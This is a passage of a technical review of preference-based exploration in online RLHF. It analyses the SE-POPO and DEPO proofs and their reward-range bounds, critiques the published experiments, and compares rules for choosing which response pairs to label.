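The next part is overestimation, the amount by which POPO's predicted win rate exceeds its true one. A reward function that predicts well on old pairs can still be wrong about a new response, but with $d$ features only a limited number of responses can be new in this sense. The matrix argument used to measure uncertainty in active learning also limits the total overestimation to about $\tfrac{1}{2\alpha}\sum_t S_t$ plus a term of order $\alpha d\log(T/d)$. Adding this to the first part cancels the squared errors and leaves the contribution of the KL penalty, which is at most $\tfrac{\beta}{4}C_{\mathrm{KL}}$ per round.

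XPO's proof is similar, but it also has to convert errors in win probability into errors in reward, which introduces the exponential factor. POPO's proof doesn't need this conversion because the labels already measure the quantity that the proof bounds.

The strength of the bonus has to balance the two leftover terms, $\tfrac{2T}{\alpha}\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)$ and $\alpha d\log(T/d)$, so $\alpha$ should be proportional to $\sqrt{T\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)/(d\log(T/d))}$. The February 2025 version of the theorem gives the reciprocal. With that value, the same proof yields a bound of order $T^{3/2}$, which is worse than the trivial bound of $T$. This looks like a slip, and inverting the value restores the stated rate.

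If a developer has a strong model to use as the sampler, POPO alone may be enough. Chen and colleagues give the example of training against GPT-4o, where a policy trained with POPO would soon beat GPT-4o about as often as the best possible policy does. The guarantee is of little use against a weak sampler, because mediocre policies also win nearly every comparison.

### Turning win rates back into rewards

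The step from preferences to rewards rests on a lemma about three responses to one prompt: the best response $y^\star$, the policy's response $y$ and the sampler's response $y'$. If $y$ is at most 1 better than $y'$, then

$$r(y^\star) - r(y) \;\le\; 20\,R_{\max}\,\big[P(y^\star\succ y') - P(y\succ y')\big].$$

A response $y$ that is at most 1 better than the sampler's wins at most 73.1% of the time. If the best response wins more than 80%, the two win rates therefore differ by at least 5 percentage points. They also differ by at least 5 points if $y$ wins less than 45%, because the best response always wins at least half its comparisons. In both cases, $20R_{\max}$ times the difference is at least $R_{\max}$, which the reward loss can't exceed. In the remaining cases, both win rates lie between 45% and 80%, where the logistic curve is steep, with a slope of at least 0.149. A closer calculation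 shows that $7R_{\max}$ would be enough.

The condition excludes the comparisons that caused the earlier problem. In the example with the weak response W, choosing B instead of A lowers the reward by about 35,000 times as much as it lowers the probability of beating W. The lemma does not apply there because B's reward is 10 higher than W's. It does apply against an opponent whose reward is 1 lower than B's, and the ratio is then only 6.7.

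A new response therefore helps the proof in one of two ways. Either its reward is more than 1 higher than that of the sampler's response, which is progress, or the policy's preference loss limits its reward loss without an exponential factor.

### Replacing the sampler, run by run

SE-POPO runs POPO $\lceil R_{\max}\rceil$ times, with $T$ labels per run. The first run uses the reference model as the sampler, and each later run uses the policy produced by the previous run. Every run starts its own policy from the reference model again, so only the sampler carries over. The output of the last run is the final policy.

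With $R_{\max} = 5$ there are five runs. Let $e = \mathrm{Reg}_{\mathrm{pref}}(T)/T$ be the average preference loss per round of a run, which we assume is the same in every run. The factor in the lemma is $20\times5 = 100$.

The first run's sampler is the reference model, whose responses can have rewards up to 5 below the best. A response in the run's output is called bad if its reward is still more than 4 below the best. A bad response is less than 1 better than the sampler's, so the lemma applies to it. The lemma limits the average reward lost through bad responses to $100e$, and each bad response loses more than 1, so they make up at most a fraction $100e$ of the output. The same argument applies to the next run, whose sampler is usually within 4 of the best.

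| Run | Sampler is within | Except for a share of | Output is within | Except for a share of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 of the best | 0 | 4 of the best | $100e$ |
| 2 | 4 | $100e$ | 3 | $200e$ |
| 3 | 3 | $200e$ | 2 | $300e$ |
| 4 | 2 | $300e$ | 1 | $400e$ |

In the fifth run, the sampler is usually within 1 of the best response, so no new response can be more than 1 better than the sampler's. The lemma then limits the average reward loss to $100e$. In the exceptional cases the policy may lose up to 5, which adds at most $5\times400e$. The final policy's expected reward is therefore at most $2{,}100e$ below the best, and keeping this gap to 0.1 requires $e$ to be about 1/21,000.

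The proof counts a gain of only one unit of reward per run, but a run can gain much more. Against an opponent 5 below the best, the best response wins 99.3% of the time. A policy that wins 98.3% of the time is about 4.1 better than that opponent, so it has closed most of the gap in one run. Gaining one unit only requires beating the same opponent 73.1% of the time. Even when the opponent is 20 below the best, a run can fall nearly 27 percentage points short of the best win rate and still gain one unit, so early runs never have to distinguish between policies that win almost every time.

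### The size of the bound

For a general reward range, the same steps give a suboptimality of order $R_{\max}^3 e$. One factor of $R_{\max}$ comes from the lemma, one from exceptions that accumulate over the runs, and one from the reward that an exceptional case can cost. For small $\beta$, $e$ is of order $\sqrt{d\log|\mathcal{R}|/T}$, so each run needs about $dR_{\max}^6\log|\mathcal{R}|/\varepsilon^2$ labels. Multiplying by the number of runs gives

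$$\tilde O\!\left(\frac{d\,R_{\max}^7\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}\right)$$

labels in total, where the tilde hides further logarithms.

This exponent comes from the February 2025 text. Chen and colleagues revised the paper in September 2025, and the NeurIPS conference published it that year as *Avoiding exp(R) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*. The published abstract still includes the claim that the number of labels is polynomial, but it includes no exponent.

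The seventh power of the reward range is large at the ranges that matter most in practice. The table compares it with the exponential factors in earlier bounds on the number of labels.

| $R_{\max}$ | $R_{\max}^7$ | $e^{R_{\max}}$ | $e^{2R_{\max}}$ | $e^{4R_{\max}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2,187 | 20 | 403 | 163,000 |
| 5 | 78,000 | 148 | 22,000 | $4.9\times10^{8}$ |
| 10 | $10^7$ | 22,000 | $4.9\times10^{8}$ | $2.4\times10^{17}$ |
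| 20 | $1.3\times10^9$ | $4.9\times10^{8}$ | $2.4\times10^{17}$ | $5.5\times10^{34}$ |
| 25 | $6.1\times10^9$ | $7.2\times10^{10}$ | $5.2\times10^{21}$ | $2.7\times10^{43}$ |

$R_{\max}^7$ is smaller than XPO's factor of $e^{4R_{\max}}$ at every range. The older dueling-bandit bounds contain $\kappa^2$, or about $e^{2R_{\max}}$. Apart from ranges close to 1, $R_{\max}^7$ is smaller than this only when the range exceeds about 6.6, where the worse response wins about once in 700 comparisons. APO's bound contains $\kappa$, or about $e^{R_{\max}}$, which moves the crossover to about 21.5. At that gap the worse response would win about once in two billion comparisons, far less often than any annotator makes a mistake.

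With $d = 10$, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and a reward range of 10, the new bound is about 100 billion labels, assuming $\log|\mathcal{R}| \approx d$ and ignoring constants. This is far below XPO's bound of $2\times10^{23}$ but several hundred times APO's bound of 220 million, which applies only to rewards that are linear in known features.

A fairer test compares SE-POPO with a single run of its own inner routine. If the reference model remains the sampler throughout, the reward loss is at most $\kappa e$, because the slope of the logistic curve is never below $1/\kappa$. At a range of 5, $\kappa$ is 150, so one run guarantees a loss of at most $150e$, compared with $2{,}100e$ after SE-POPO's five runs. The single run therefore needs about a thousandth as many labels as SE-POPO to reach a given accuracy. At a range of 10 it needs about a seventh as many, and above a range of about 12 SE-POPO has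 the better guarantee.

Much of this disadvantage comes from loose steps in the proof. In the induction, a bad response has a reward more than 1 below the best response's and at most 1 above that of the sampler's response, so its win probability is at least 0.15 lower than the best response's. The share of bad responses therefore grows by at most $6.7e$ per run, instead of $20R_{\max}e$. This removes one factor of $R_{\max}$ from the suboptimality and two from the number of labels, which lowers $R_{\max}^7$ to $R_{\max}^5$ with no change to the algorithm. Using the sharper constant of 7 in the last run too makes SE-POPO's guarantee better than the single run's for reward ranges of about 7 or more.

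The theorem is therefore strong evidence that changing the opponent removes the exponential dependence on the reward range, but the exponent in its polynomial bound is a poor guide to how many labels a project would need.

### What the theorem assumes

The analysis assumes that a hidden reward generates the labels through the Bradley–Terry model and that the resulting win probabilities are linear in $d$ known features. Together, these assumptions can make $d$ much larger than the number of features in the reward. For example, if the reward gap of a pair is a single feature $z$ times an unknown weight $\theta$, the win probability is $\sigma(\theta z)$. The curves for different weights are not linear combinations of one another, so the class needs one feature for each candidate weight, although the reward has only one feature.

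Chen and colleagues extend the theorem beyond linear win probabilities in an appendix. They replace $d$ with a version of the generalized eluder coefficient, a relative of the eluder dimension, which counts how often a comparison can still surprise a learner whose estimates fit all earlier ones. Their coefficient is the smallest $d$ for which every sequence of policies $\pi_t$ and reward functions $r_t$ satisfies

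$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{\pi_t}\big[P_{r_t}-P^\star\big] \;\le\; \sqrt{d\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{s<t}\mathbb{E}_{\pi_s}\big[(P_{r_t}-P^\star)^2\big]} + \sqrt{dT}.$$

$P_{r_t}$ and $P^\star$ are the predicted and true probabilities that a response from the policy beats one from the sampler. $d$ must be large if reward functions can repeatedly fit all the old comparisons and still be badly wrong about the new one.

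For one prompt with $N$ possible responses, $d$ is at most of order $N$ up to logarithms, whatever the reward range, so SE-POPO's bound has no exponential factor hidden in $d$. The worst case is less favourable when rewards are linear in known features.

Suppose the reward depends on 100 features and a constant term. A 100-dimensional space has room for more than a million directions that are all at least 60° apart. Suppose a million responses each have a different one of these directions, and the sampler always produces the same additional response, which has reward 0. Each of the million directions also defines a candidate reward function, which gives each of the million responses a reward of $20(\cos\varphi - 1)$, where $\varphi$ is the angle between the response's direction and the function's. The response whose direction matches the function's then ties with the sampler's response, while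 the others have rewards at least 10 lower and nearly always lose to it.

A learner that tries these responses in turn loses one comparison after another. Each loss is evidence against the reward function that favoured that response, but provides almost no information about the others, which all predicted the loss. In this example the coefficient is over 200,000. If annotators could report exact rewards, about 100 reports would determine all the weights. The gap arises because labels saturate, showing that a response is much worse than the sampler's but not by how much.

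Zhang and colleagues also note, in general terms, that global eluder dimensions can be pessimistic because they reflect the flattest part of the curve. SE-POPO removes the exponential factor that multiplied $d$ in earlier bounds, but $d$ itself can still contain an exponential factor when rewards are linear in features.

The theorem also requires $\beta$ to shrink faster than $1/\sqrt{T}$. The KL penalty adds a term of order $\beta R_{\max}^3 C_{\mathrm{KL}}$ to the suboptimality. If the reference model gives the best response a probability of one in a million, $C_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is 13.8. With a reward range of 5 and a target of 0.1, $\beta$ must then be below about 0.00006, even ignoring constants. To represent a reward gap of 5 at that $\beta$, the policy's log-ratios for two responses must differ by more than 80,000. At $\beta = 0.1$, the value used in Chen and colleagues' experiments,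 they would differ by 50.

The small $\beta$ is partly a strength of the result. The bounds for online DPO and VPO grow exponentially in $1/\beta$, while SE-POPO's does not, so the theorem covers policies that move far from the reference model. But in practice developers want the penalty to limit that movement somewhat.

Finally, the developer has to know the reward range, because it sets the number of runs. With too few runs, the last sampler may still be far below the best response, and the argument for the final run fails. Extra runs don't cause this problem, because the sampler stays within about 1 of the best once it gets there, but they use more labels. A developer who doubles the estimate of $R_{\max}$ to be safe, and also uses it to set the length of each run as in the theorem, needs 128 times as many labels.

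### Whether the result concerns rewards

SE-POPO's main theorem bounds the expected reward that the final policy loses, which is the standard measure of suboptimality. Preference-based regret, measured against a fixed sampler within each run of POPO, is an intermediate step. An outer loop changes the sampler between runs so that the result can be converted back into reward. In their 2026 paper on saturation, Zhang and colleagues write that Chen and colleagues avoid the exponential factor by using preference-based regret instead of reward-based regret, which describes POPO accurately but leaves out this outer loop.

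SE-POPO's theorem guarantees only the quality of the last policy, whereas reward regret counts the losses in every round. In the example with a range of 5, the policies of the first run could earn a reward 4 below the best in every round, and every step of the proof would still hold. These losses would matter to a company that learns from live users, but may not matter to one that pays annotators to compare draft answers before release.

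The learner can get a regret bound by spending about $T^{2/3}$ of the $T$ rounds on SE-POPO and using the resulting policy for the rest. The losses during and after learning then both grow like $T^{2/3}$, multiplied by a power of $R_{\max}$. This is worse than the usual $\sqrt{T}$, so it remained open after SE-POPO whether reward regret could grow like $\sqrt{T}$ without an exponential factor for general classes of reward functions. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025), which appeared seven months later, claims the first regret bound for online RLHF that is polynomial in all the model's parameters, but in a multi-armed bandit setting. Zhang and colleagues address general reward classes with a different rule for choosing the opponent.

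## Tests of preference-based exploration and of the choice of sampler

Chen and colleagues also tested SE-POPO on a language model. They started from Llama-3-8B-SFT, an 8-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on example answers but not on preferences, and ran three iterations on prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset. A reward model, GRM-Llama3-8B, picked the better response in each pair instead of human annotators. They ran iterative DPO and XPO as baselines with the same prompts, reward model and code.

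### Results after three iterations

Chen and colleagues then used the same reward model to evaluate the trained models on held-out prompts from the training distribution and on AlpacaEval prompts. They also ran two public benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench (a test of multi-turn conversation), which use a different language model as the judge.

| After the third iteration | Iterative DPO | XPO | SE-POPO |
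|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate on held-out prompts (%) | 72.37 | 73.01 | 73.33 |
| Win rate on AlpacaEval prompts (%) | 91.30 | 91.80 | 92.42 |
| AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length (%) | 36.10 | 38.23 | 40.12 |
| MT-Bench (out of 10) | 8.28 | 8.21 | 8.39 |
| Average response length on AlpacaEval 2 | 2,257 | 2,346 | 2,358 |

The opponent in the first two rows is apparently the starting model.

SE-POPO has the highest score on every measure of quality, but its leads are small, and the paper gives no error bars or repeated runs. If the outcomes for two models were independent, separating 73.33% from 73.01% by two standard errors would take about 150,000 prompts, and separating 73.33% from 72.37% would take about 17,000. Using the same prompts for both models lowers these numbers, but adding prompts does not account for randomness in training. Xie and colleagues warned that a new random seed can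 change win rates by 3 to 4 points. On AlpacaEval 2, SE-POPO leads XPO by 1.9 points and DPO by 4.0.

Tuning may account for some of the exploration methods' lead over DPO. Chen and colleagues tried five values of the bonus weight $\alpha$ for these methods and chose by performance on AlpacaEval, the same benchmark on which they reported results. DPO has no $\alpha$ to tune. Picking the best of five equally good runs raises the score by 1.2 standard deviations on average, or about 1.7 points if the standard deviation is 1.5 points. XPO's 2.1-point lead over DPO is some evidence of a real effect, because it nearly matches the lead that Xie and colleagues found in their own runs.

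Chen and colleagues put little weight on the public benchmarks. They argue that in practice the same people would supply the training labels and judge the result, so developers would learn little from using a different judge. But a reward model is only a proxy for people. A policy trained on its choices can learn its quirks, and the same reward model will then score those quirks highly, so a different judge is a useful check.

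The paper calls SE-POPO more sample-efficient, although all three methods used the same number of labels. Interpolating between iterations gives a rough estimate of how many fewer labels SE-POPO needed to match DPO. If SE-POPO improved steadily during its third iteration, it passed DPO's final held-out win rate about four-fifths of the way through that iteration, with 6% fewer labels. The same calculation on the AlpacaEval prompts gives 11%.

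Better data cannot explain all of SE-POPO's lead over DPO. In the first iteration, every method trained on pairs from the same starting model, so the bonus could not yet affect which responses the reward model compared. Yet after that iteration SE-POPO led DPO by 1.9 points on the AlpacaEval prompts, more than its final lead of 1.1. The results on the held-out prompts are more consistent with a benefit from exploration. SE-POPO's lead there was 0.1 points after the first iteration and 1.7 after the second, for which each method's own policy had generated the pairs.

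Response length is another possible explanation for SE-POPO's lead. Training roughly doubled the average length from its initial 1,182, and SE-POPO's responses were 9% longer than DPO's after the first iteration and 4% longer at the end. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to the bonus, which lowers the probability of responses the model has already produced. The model can lower that probability by becoming less likely to stop where those responses stopped. They suspect the full bonus, which also favours raising the probability of new responses, would reduce the effect, but they did not test this. The reward model's win rates are not adjusted for length, but AlpacaEval 2's are, so length alone probably doesn't explain SE-POPO's lead on AlpacaEval 2.

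SE-POPO scored highest on four of nine academic tests, by margins of 0.02 to 0.67 points. XPO scored highest on three and DPO on two, according to the printed scores, but the paper's text gives two for XPO and three for DPO.

### The tested algorithm and the analysed one

SE-POPO's polynomial bound depends on replacing the sampler as the policy improves. In the experiments, all three methods did this, with or without a bonus in the training objective, because the latest policy generated both responses for each batch of prompts. The implementations differed only in that bonus. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about the outer loop, the part of SE-POPO that removes the exponential factor.

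The tested version also differed from the theorem in using the simplified bonus and in training on the current batch instead of on all the pairs collected during a run. The latest policy became both the starting point and the reference model for the next iteration, whereas in the theorem every run starts again from the original reference model. The test used three runs, while the number in the theorem depends on the reward range.

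The bonuses in SE-POPO and XPO were also similar. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, the gradient of SE-POPO's bonus with respect to a response's log-probability has an initial magnitude of $\alpha\beta\,\sigma'(0) = 0.0025$. For XPO, with $\alpha = 0.001$, the magnitude stays at 0.001. The logistic curve in SE-POPO's bonus matters only once implicit rewards have moved by a unit or more. Until then, the bonus acts like XPO's with 2.5 times the weight. The search for $\alpha$ included 0.001 and 0.01 but nothing in between, so SE-POPO may simply have benefited from a better weight. For both methods, Chen and colleagues halved the weight in the second iteration and set it to zero in the third.

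### How to test the effect of the reward range

No experiment in the paper varies $R_{\max}$, so none tests the theorem's main prediction. The test would need an annotator whose reward range the researcher controls. For example, a program could multiply the reward model's scores by a constant $c$ and then draw each label at random from the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(c\,[s(x,y) - s(x,y')]\big),$$

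where $s$ is the original score. Increasing $c$ widens the reward range. The random draw is essential, because if the higher score always wins, multiplying all scores by ten changes no labels. Chen and colleagues do not say which rule their reward model followed.

The researcher would then count the labels each method needs to bring the policy within a fixed distance, such as 0.5, of the best reward, at reward ranges of 2, 5, 10 and so on. A small problem with a known best response would be the easiest place to start. If the theory is right, the count for a method with a fixed, weak sampler should grow exponentially with the range, as it did in the example with the weak response W, while SE-POPO's count should grow much more slowly. The test should also include iterative DPO with a regularly updated sampler and no bonus, to separate the effect of the opponent from that of the bonus.

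### Two responses from the current policy, or one from the reference model

Chen and colleagues tested the choice of opponent separately, using iterative DPO without any bonus. In one version, the current policy generated both responses. In the other, the original reference model generated the second response. The table gives win rates over the reference model and average rewards, as printed in the February 2025 version.

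| Source of the two responses | Win rate, iteration 2 | Win rate, iteration 3 | Average reward, iteration 2 | Average reward, iteration 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both from the current policy | 86.95 | 91.24 | −3.35 | −2.63 |
| One from the reference model | 86.83 | 89.44 | −4.09 | −0.02 |

The last column contradicts the text, which describes the rewards of the version with the reference model as relatively unchanged between the two iterations. In the table, they rose by 4.07, while the other version's rose by 0.72. The two entries are probably swapped, since the main results list an average reward of −0.02 and a win rate of 91.30% on the AlpacaEval prompts for the third iteration of iterative DPO, which draws both responses from the current policy. With the entries swapped back, the average reward rises by 3.33 when both responses come from the current policy and by 1.46 when one comes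 from the reference model.

On that reading, the result supports the argument against weak opponents, but saturation may not fully explain it. Before the third iteration, the policy beat the starting model about 87% of the time. If the reward gap were the same on every prompt, each comparison would still carry 45% as much information about the gap as a comparison between equals. Before the second iteration, it would carry about 70% as much. Real gaps vary, so many pairs must be more saturated than this. Another, simpler explanation is that with one response from an old model, the training data contain fewer of the current policy's own responses, and part of DPO's training goes to lowering the probability of text that the policy already rarely produces. Here too, the paper reports no repeated runs.

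Saturation also slows optimisation, even with unlimited labels. For a pair with true gap $\Delta$ and estimated gap $\hat\Delta$, the average gradient of the DPO loss has magnitude $\beta\,|\sigma(\Delta)-\sigma(\hat\Delta)|$. An error of 3 in the estimated gap gives a gradient of $0.0009\beta$ when the true gap is 10 and the estimate is 7, but $0.45\beta$, about 520 times as large, when the true gap is 0 and the estimate is 3. A sampler that produces closely matched pairs therefore speeds up gradient descent as well as improving statistical efficiency.

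### A bonus based on past comparisons

SE-POPO's bonus does not measure how well earlier labels already cover a pair. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, propose a method called DEPO that adds such a measure. They use the covariance-based uncertainty from active learning to define a confidence radius

$$b(x,y,y') = w\,\|z\|_{V^{-1}},$$

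where $z$ is the feature difference between the two responses, $V$ sums up past comparisons and $w$ sets the width. The bonus is then the average optimistic win probability against the sampler:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\pi_{\mathrm{sam}}}\big[\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y)-\hat r(x,y')+b(x,y,y')\big)\big].$$

Suppose two responses both have an estimated gap of 0 to their opponent, but past comparisons cover the first well and the second poorly, so their radii are 0.1 and 2. The first then counts as winning 52% of the time and the second 88%, which makes the policy more likely to try the second.

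The researchers compute features by averaging the last hidden layer of the frozen reference model over a response's tokens and projecting the result to 512 dimensions. The algorithm updates its sampler to the current policy every $H$ rounds, which keeps the opponent fixed within each block. In the experiments, however, the current policy generated both responses by default.

Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison from the SE-POPO paper and added LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. On these problems, they trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct and preferred the program in each pair that passed more test cases. They label Chen and colleagues' method POPO.

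| After the third iteration | Iterative DPO | XPO | POPO | DEPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate on held-out prompts (%) | 72.5 | 72.9 | 73.2 | 74.1 |
| Win rate on AlpacaEval prompts (%) | 91.2 | 91.6 | 92.4 | 92.8 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (%) | 36.14 | 38.23 | 40.13 | 41.56 |
| LiveCodeBench, easy (% solved) | 57.6 | 58.4 | 58.2 | 62.5 |
| LiveCodeBench, medium (% solved) | 14.5 | 15.2 | 15.0 | 18.8 |
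| LiveCodeBench, hard (% solved) | 8.7 | 9.4 | 9.2 | 9.7 |

The chat results are hard to interpret. The paper reports ± values of 0.57 to 0.71 for AlpacaEval 2 but does not explain what they measure. Its baseline scores on that benchmark are within 0.04 points of those in the SE-POPO paper, though independent runs with that much variation would usually differ by much more. DEPO with its default sampler won 92.8% of comparisons on the AlpacaEval prompts in the main results but 92.5% in an ablation, a difference nearly as large as its lead over POPO.

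A weaker KL penalty may explain that lead. DEPO's main results use $\beta = 0.03$, whereas Chen and colleagues used 0.1. When Zhang and colleagues ran DEPO with $\beta = 0.1$, it scored slightly below POPO on the AlpacaEval prompts (a win rate of 92.3% against 92.4%), on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and on the GSM8K mathematics problems. If the baselines kept $\beta = 0.1$, as their nearly identical scores suggest, most of the apparent gain on these three measures comes from the different penalty.

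The programming results are more interesting because correct and incorrect programs naturally differ widely in reward. DEPO solved about 4 percentage points more of the easy and medium problems than any baseline, though the paper gives no error bars for this test. POPO scored 0.2 points below XPO at every difficulty level, so the preference-based bonus showed no benefit on this example of the kind of task that motivated it. This experiment also did not measure the reward range, and all the methods again used the same sampler design.

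It is also doubtful that the covariance term caused DEPO's gains. To avoid generating new responses during training, the practical version computes the radius only on past pairs, where it does not depend on the policy. The radius can then affect training only by shifting the point on the logistic curve where the bonus gradient is evaluated. The researchers scale the radius to about 0.02 for the median pair, which changes that pair's bonus gradient by at most 2%. For a pair ten times as uncertain, the change is at most 22%. As printed, the practical objective also rewards a higher probability for the sampler's response, whereas SE-POPO's bonus rewards a lower one, but this may be a misprint.

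Zhang and colleagues report that DEPO's comparisons cover more directions in feature space, but their figures for the two measures of coverage are inconsistent. For DPO, the ten largest directions account for 69% of the total variation. By the paper's formula, the effective dimension can then be at most 21, or 4% of the 512 dimensions, yet the reported figure is 73%. DEPO ranks first on both measures, but at least one set of numbers must be wrong or follow a different definition.

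An ablation with DEPO also found that the current policy was a better source of opponents than the reference model, with third-iteration win rates of 92.5% and 91.7% respectively. This is weaker confirmation than it seems, because the average rewards for the reference-model version, −4.09 and −2.63, match to two decimal places those in Chen and colleagues' ablation of iterative DPO. These rewards do support the view that the third-iteration entries in the earlier table are swapped.

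### The exponential factor in DEPO's guarantee

Zhang and colleagues assume that rewards are linear in $d$ known features and that no reward gap exceeds $S$, which plays the role of $R_{\max}$. They write $\kappa_S$ for the smallest slope of the logistic curve over that range, which is at least $e^{-S}/4$. The width of the confidence radius contains $1/\kappa_S$, and the general version of their theorem is

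$$\mathrm{Reg}_{\mathrm{pref}}(T) \;\lesssim\; d\sqrt{T}\,e^{O(S)} + \sqrt{T}\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta),$$

up to further logarithms.

The exponential factor therefore reappears in the bound on preference regret, whereas POPO's bound has no explicit factor of this kind. The paper acknowledges this and treats its contribution as separate from earlier improvements in the dependence on the reward range. At $S = 10$, $1/\kappa_S$ is about 22,000. With $d = 10$, ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound drops below the trivial bound of $T$ only after about 50 billion rounds. The theorem also gives no guarantee on reward, because it has no step like SE-POPO's for converting preference regret into reward regret.

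The factor comes from extra steps in DEPO's proof. POPO's proof works with win probabilities throughout, whereas DEPO's first bounds the error in the reward gap, using the flattest slope of the logistic curve. It then converts that error back into win probability using the steepest slope, ¼. For a saturated pair, the actual slope is tiny in both conversions, so much of the loss should cancel.

A better proof would not be enough, because the theoretical algorithm uses the same radius to choose its policy. With a width of at least 22,000, the optimistic win probability stays close to 1 for nearly every pair until past comparisons have reduced $\|z\|_{V^{-1}}$ to about 1/22,000, which takes roughly 500 million unit comparisons in each direction. Until then, the bonus is nearly the same for familiar and unfamiliar responses. The practical version avoids this problem by using a small tuned constant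 instead of the theoretical width, but the guarantee does not cover that version.

The theorem has a second version for tasks in which the comparisons always cover every direction of feature space to some degree $\gamma$. It replaces $d\sqrt{T}$ with $\sqrt{dT/\gamma}$ plus a term that does not grow with $T$. Under the paper's assumptions, this cannot improve the bound, although Zhang and colleagues present it as an improvement for diverse data. Feature differences have length at most 1, so their average squared length is also at most 1. This total is split among $d$ directions, so $\gamma \le 1/d$. The $\sqrt{dT/\gamma}$ term is therefore at least $\sqrt{d^2T} = d\sqrt{T}$, and it is still multiplied by $e^{O(S)}$.

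The difference between DEPO and POPO is smaller than it looks from their formulas, because POPO's $d$ can itself contain an exponential factor when only the rewards are linear. DEPO's $d$ is the number of features in the reward, so any exponential factor has to appear separately.

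## Which pairs to label in language-model training: the rules of 2025 and 2026

Exploration bonuses do not determine which of the generated responses an annotator should compare, and the experiments of 2024 did not establish whether near-ties or pairs with a large estimated reward gap are better to label. Later, Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, recommended pairs with a moderate reward gap, while Melikidze and colleagues recommended those with the largest predicted gaps. Melikidze and colleagues report that 5,000 to 10,000 such pairs train a better model than 60,000 random ones.

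### Fisher information and moderate gaps

Shen and colleagues take their rule from the statistics of experimental design. With $z_i$ for the feature difference in comparison $i$, as before, the Fisher information about the reward's weights is

$$\mathcal{I} = \sum_i \sigma'(\Delta_i)\, z_i z_i^\top.$$

APO uses the same slope-weighted sum for past comparisons. A D-optimal design chooses the comparisons that maximise the determinant of $\mathcal{I}$, which makes the region of plausible weights as small as possible. It also takes into account the slope of the candidate comparison, which APO's rule does not. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* says D-optimal design is particularly popular in recent work.

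A comparison adds a lot of information if the responses differ strongly in their features and the winner is hard to predict. These conditions conflict because larger feature differences usually mean larger reward gaps, which make the winner easier to predict. For pairs that differ in the same direction, the reward gap $\Delta$ grows in proportion to the length of the feature difference $z$, so the information is proportional to $\Delta^2\sigma'(\Delta)$. The information peaks at a gap of 2.4, where the better response wins 92% of the time. A gap of 1 gives 45% of the peak information, a gap of 5 gives 38%, and a gap of 10 gives 1%.

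Suppose the current estimate gives correctness a weight of 5 and brevity a weight of 1, and the learner can label one of four pairs. Before any labels, the information matrix is the identity.

| Pair | $z$ (correctness, brevity) | Estimated gap | $\sigma'(\Delta)$ | $\sigma'(\Delta)\,zz^\top$ | Determinant after the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: correct answer, wrong answer | (2, 0) | 10 | 0.000045 | $\begin{pmatrix}0.00018&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$ | 1.0002 |
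| B: one has a small error | (0.5, 0) | 2.5 | 0.070 | $\begin{pmatrix}0.018&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$ | 1.018 |
| C: equally correct, one shorter | (0, 1.5) | 1.5 | 0.149 | $\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&0.336\end{pmatrix}$ | 1.336 |
| D: slightly more correct, but longer | (0.1, −0.5) | 0 | 0.25 | $\begin{pmatrix}0.0025&-0.0125\\-0.0125&0.0625\end{pmatrix}$ | 1.065 |

The D-optimal rule picks C, which adds about 1,800 times as much information as A. A rule that maximises the predicted gap picks A, and so does a design that leaves out the slope, because A has the longest feature difference. Entropy sampling, which looks for a predicted win probability near one half, picks D. If the learner takes its past labels into account and has many pairs of each kind, the D-optimal rule switches from C to B after 55 labels on brevity.

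*CoAct* (2026) describes Muldrew and colleagues' baseline as selecting the pairs with the smallest estimated gaps, but their rule selected the pairs with the largest. Readers comparing published baselines should therefore check which rule each paper ran.

The last layer of a neural reward model is linear in its input activations, although the full model is not linear in known features. Shen and colleagues therefore use these activations as features and take the slopes from the model's current predictions. Finding the best batch exactly would mean comparing an enormous number of subsets, so they approximate the determinant by a linear function of the pairs included. In effect, this scores each pair by $\sigma'(\Delta)\, z^\top M^{-1} z$, where $M$ is the information matrix of the whole pool. Two near-identical pairs get nearly the same score, so a large batch may contain both. This could be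 one reason their method worked better with small batches and frequent retraining.

Shen and colleagues ran their experiments on two Anthropic datasets, one on helpfulness and one on harmlessness, with responses from Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Llama-3-8B. Existing reward models served as annotators. The researchers compared eight rules, each of which picked 125 to 1,000 pairs per round from about 20,000 candidates. They measured how well the trained reward model ranked 500 responses to each test prompt and how highly the annotator model scored its top choice. Over five seeds, the D-optimal rule and a version of it that accounts for past labels did best on both measures and varied less than the alternatives, which included the largest-gap rule and entropy sampling. The paper presents these results as curves and doesn't state how many labels the two rules saved.

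Retraining the small reward network on 10,000 labels takes only a few minutes on a GPU server because the text embeddings stay fixed. Letting annotators compare responses to different prompts improved most results further, especially for entropy sampling.

### Uncertainty in the model being trained

Shen and colleagues measure uncertainty in a separate reward model. Lin, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *ActiveDPO*, measure it in the language model that DPO is training. They replace the feature vector with the gradient of the implicit reward $\hat r$ with respect to the model's parameters, and select the pair that maximises

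$$\big\|\nabla \hat r(x,y_1) - \nabla \hat r(x,y_2)\big\|_{V^{-1}},$$

where $V$ is the usual covariance matrix, built from these gradient differences. A pair scores highly if training on it would move the parameters in a direction that earlier pairs did not cover. The method updates $V$ after each choice, even within a batch, which discourages near-duplicates.

The gradients take a lot of compute because every candidate response needs a forward and a backward pass through the language model. Lin and colleagues compute gradients only for LoRA adapters, a small set of added parameters equal to 1–2% of the model's size. For a model with 7 billion parameters, that is still around 100 million numbers per response. A random projection reduces them to 8,192, so the matrix $V$ has 67 million entries. Larger projections brought no further gain.

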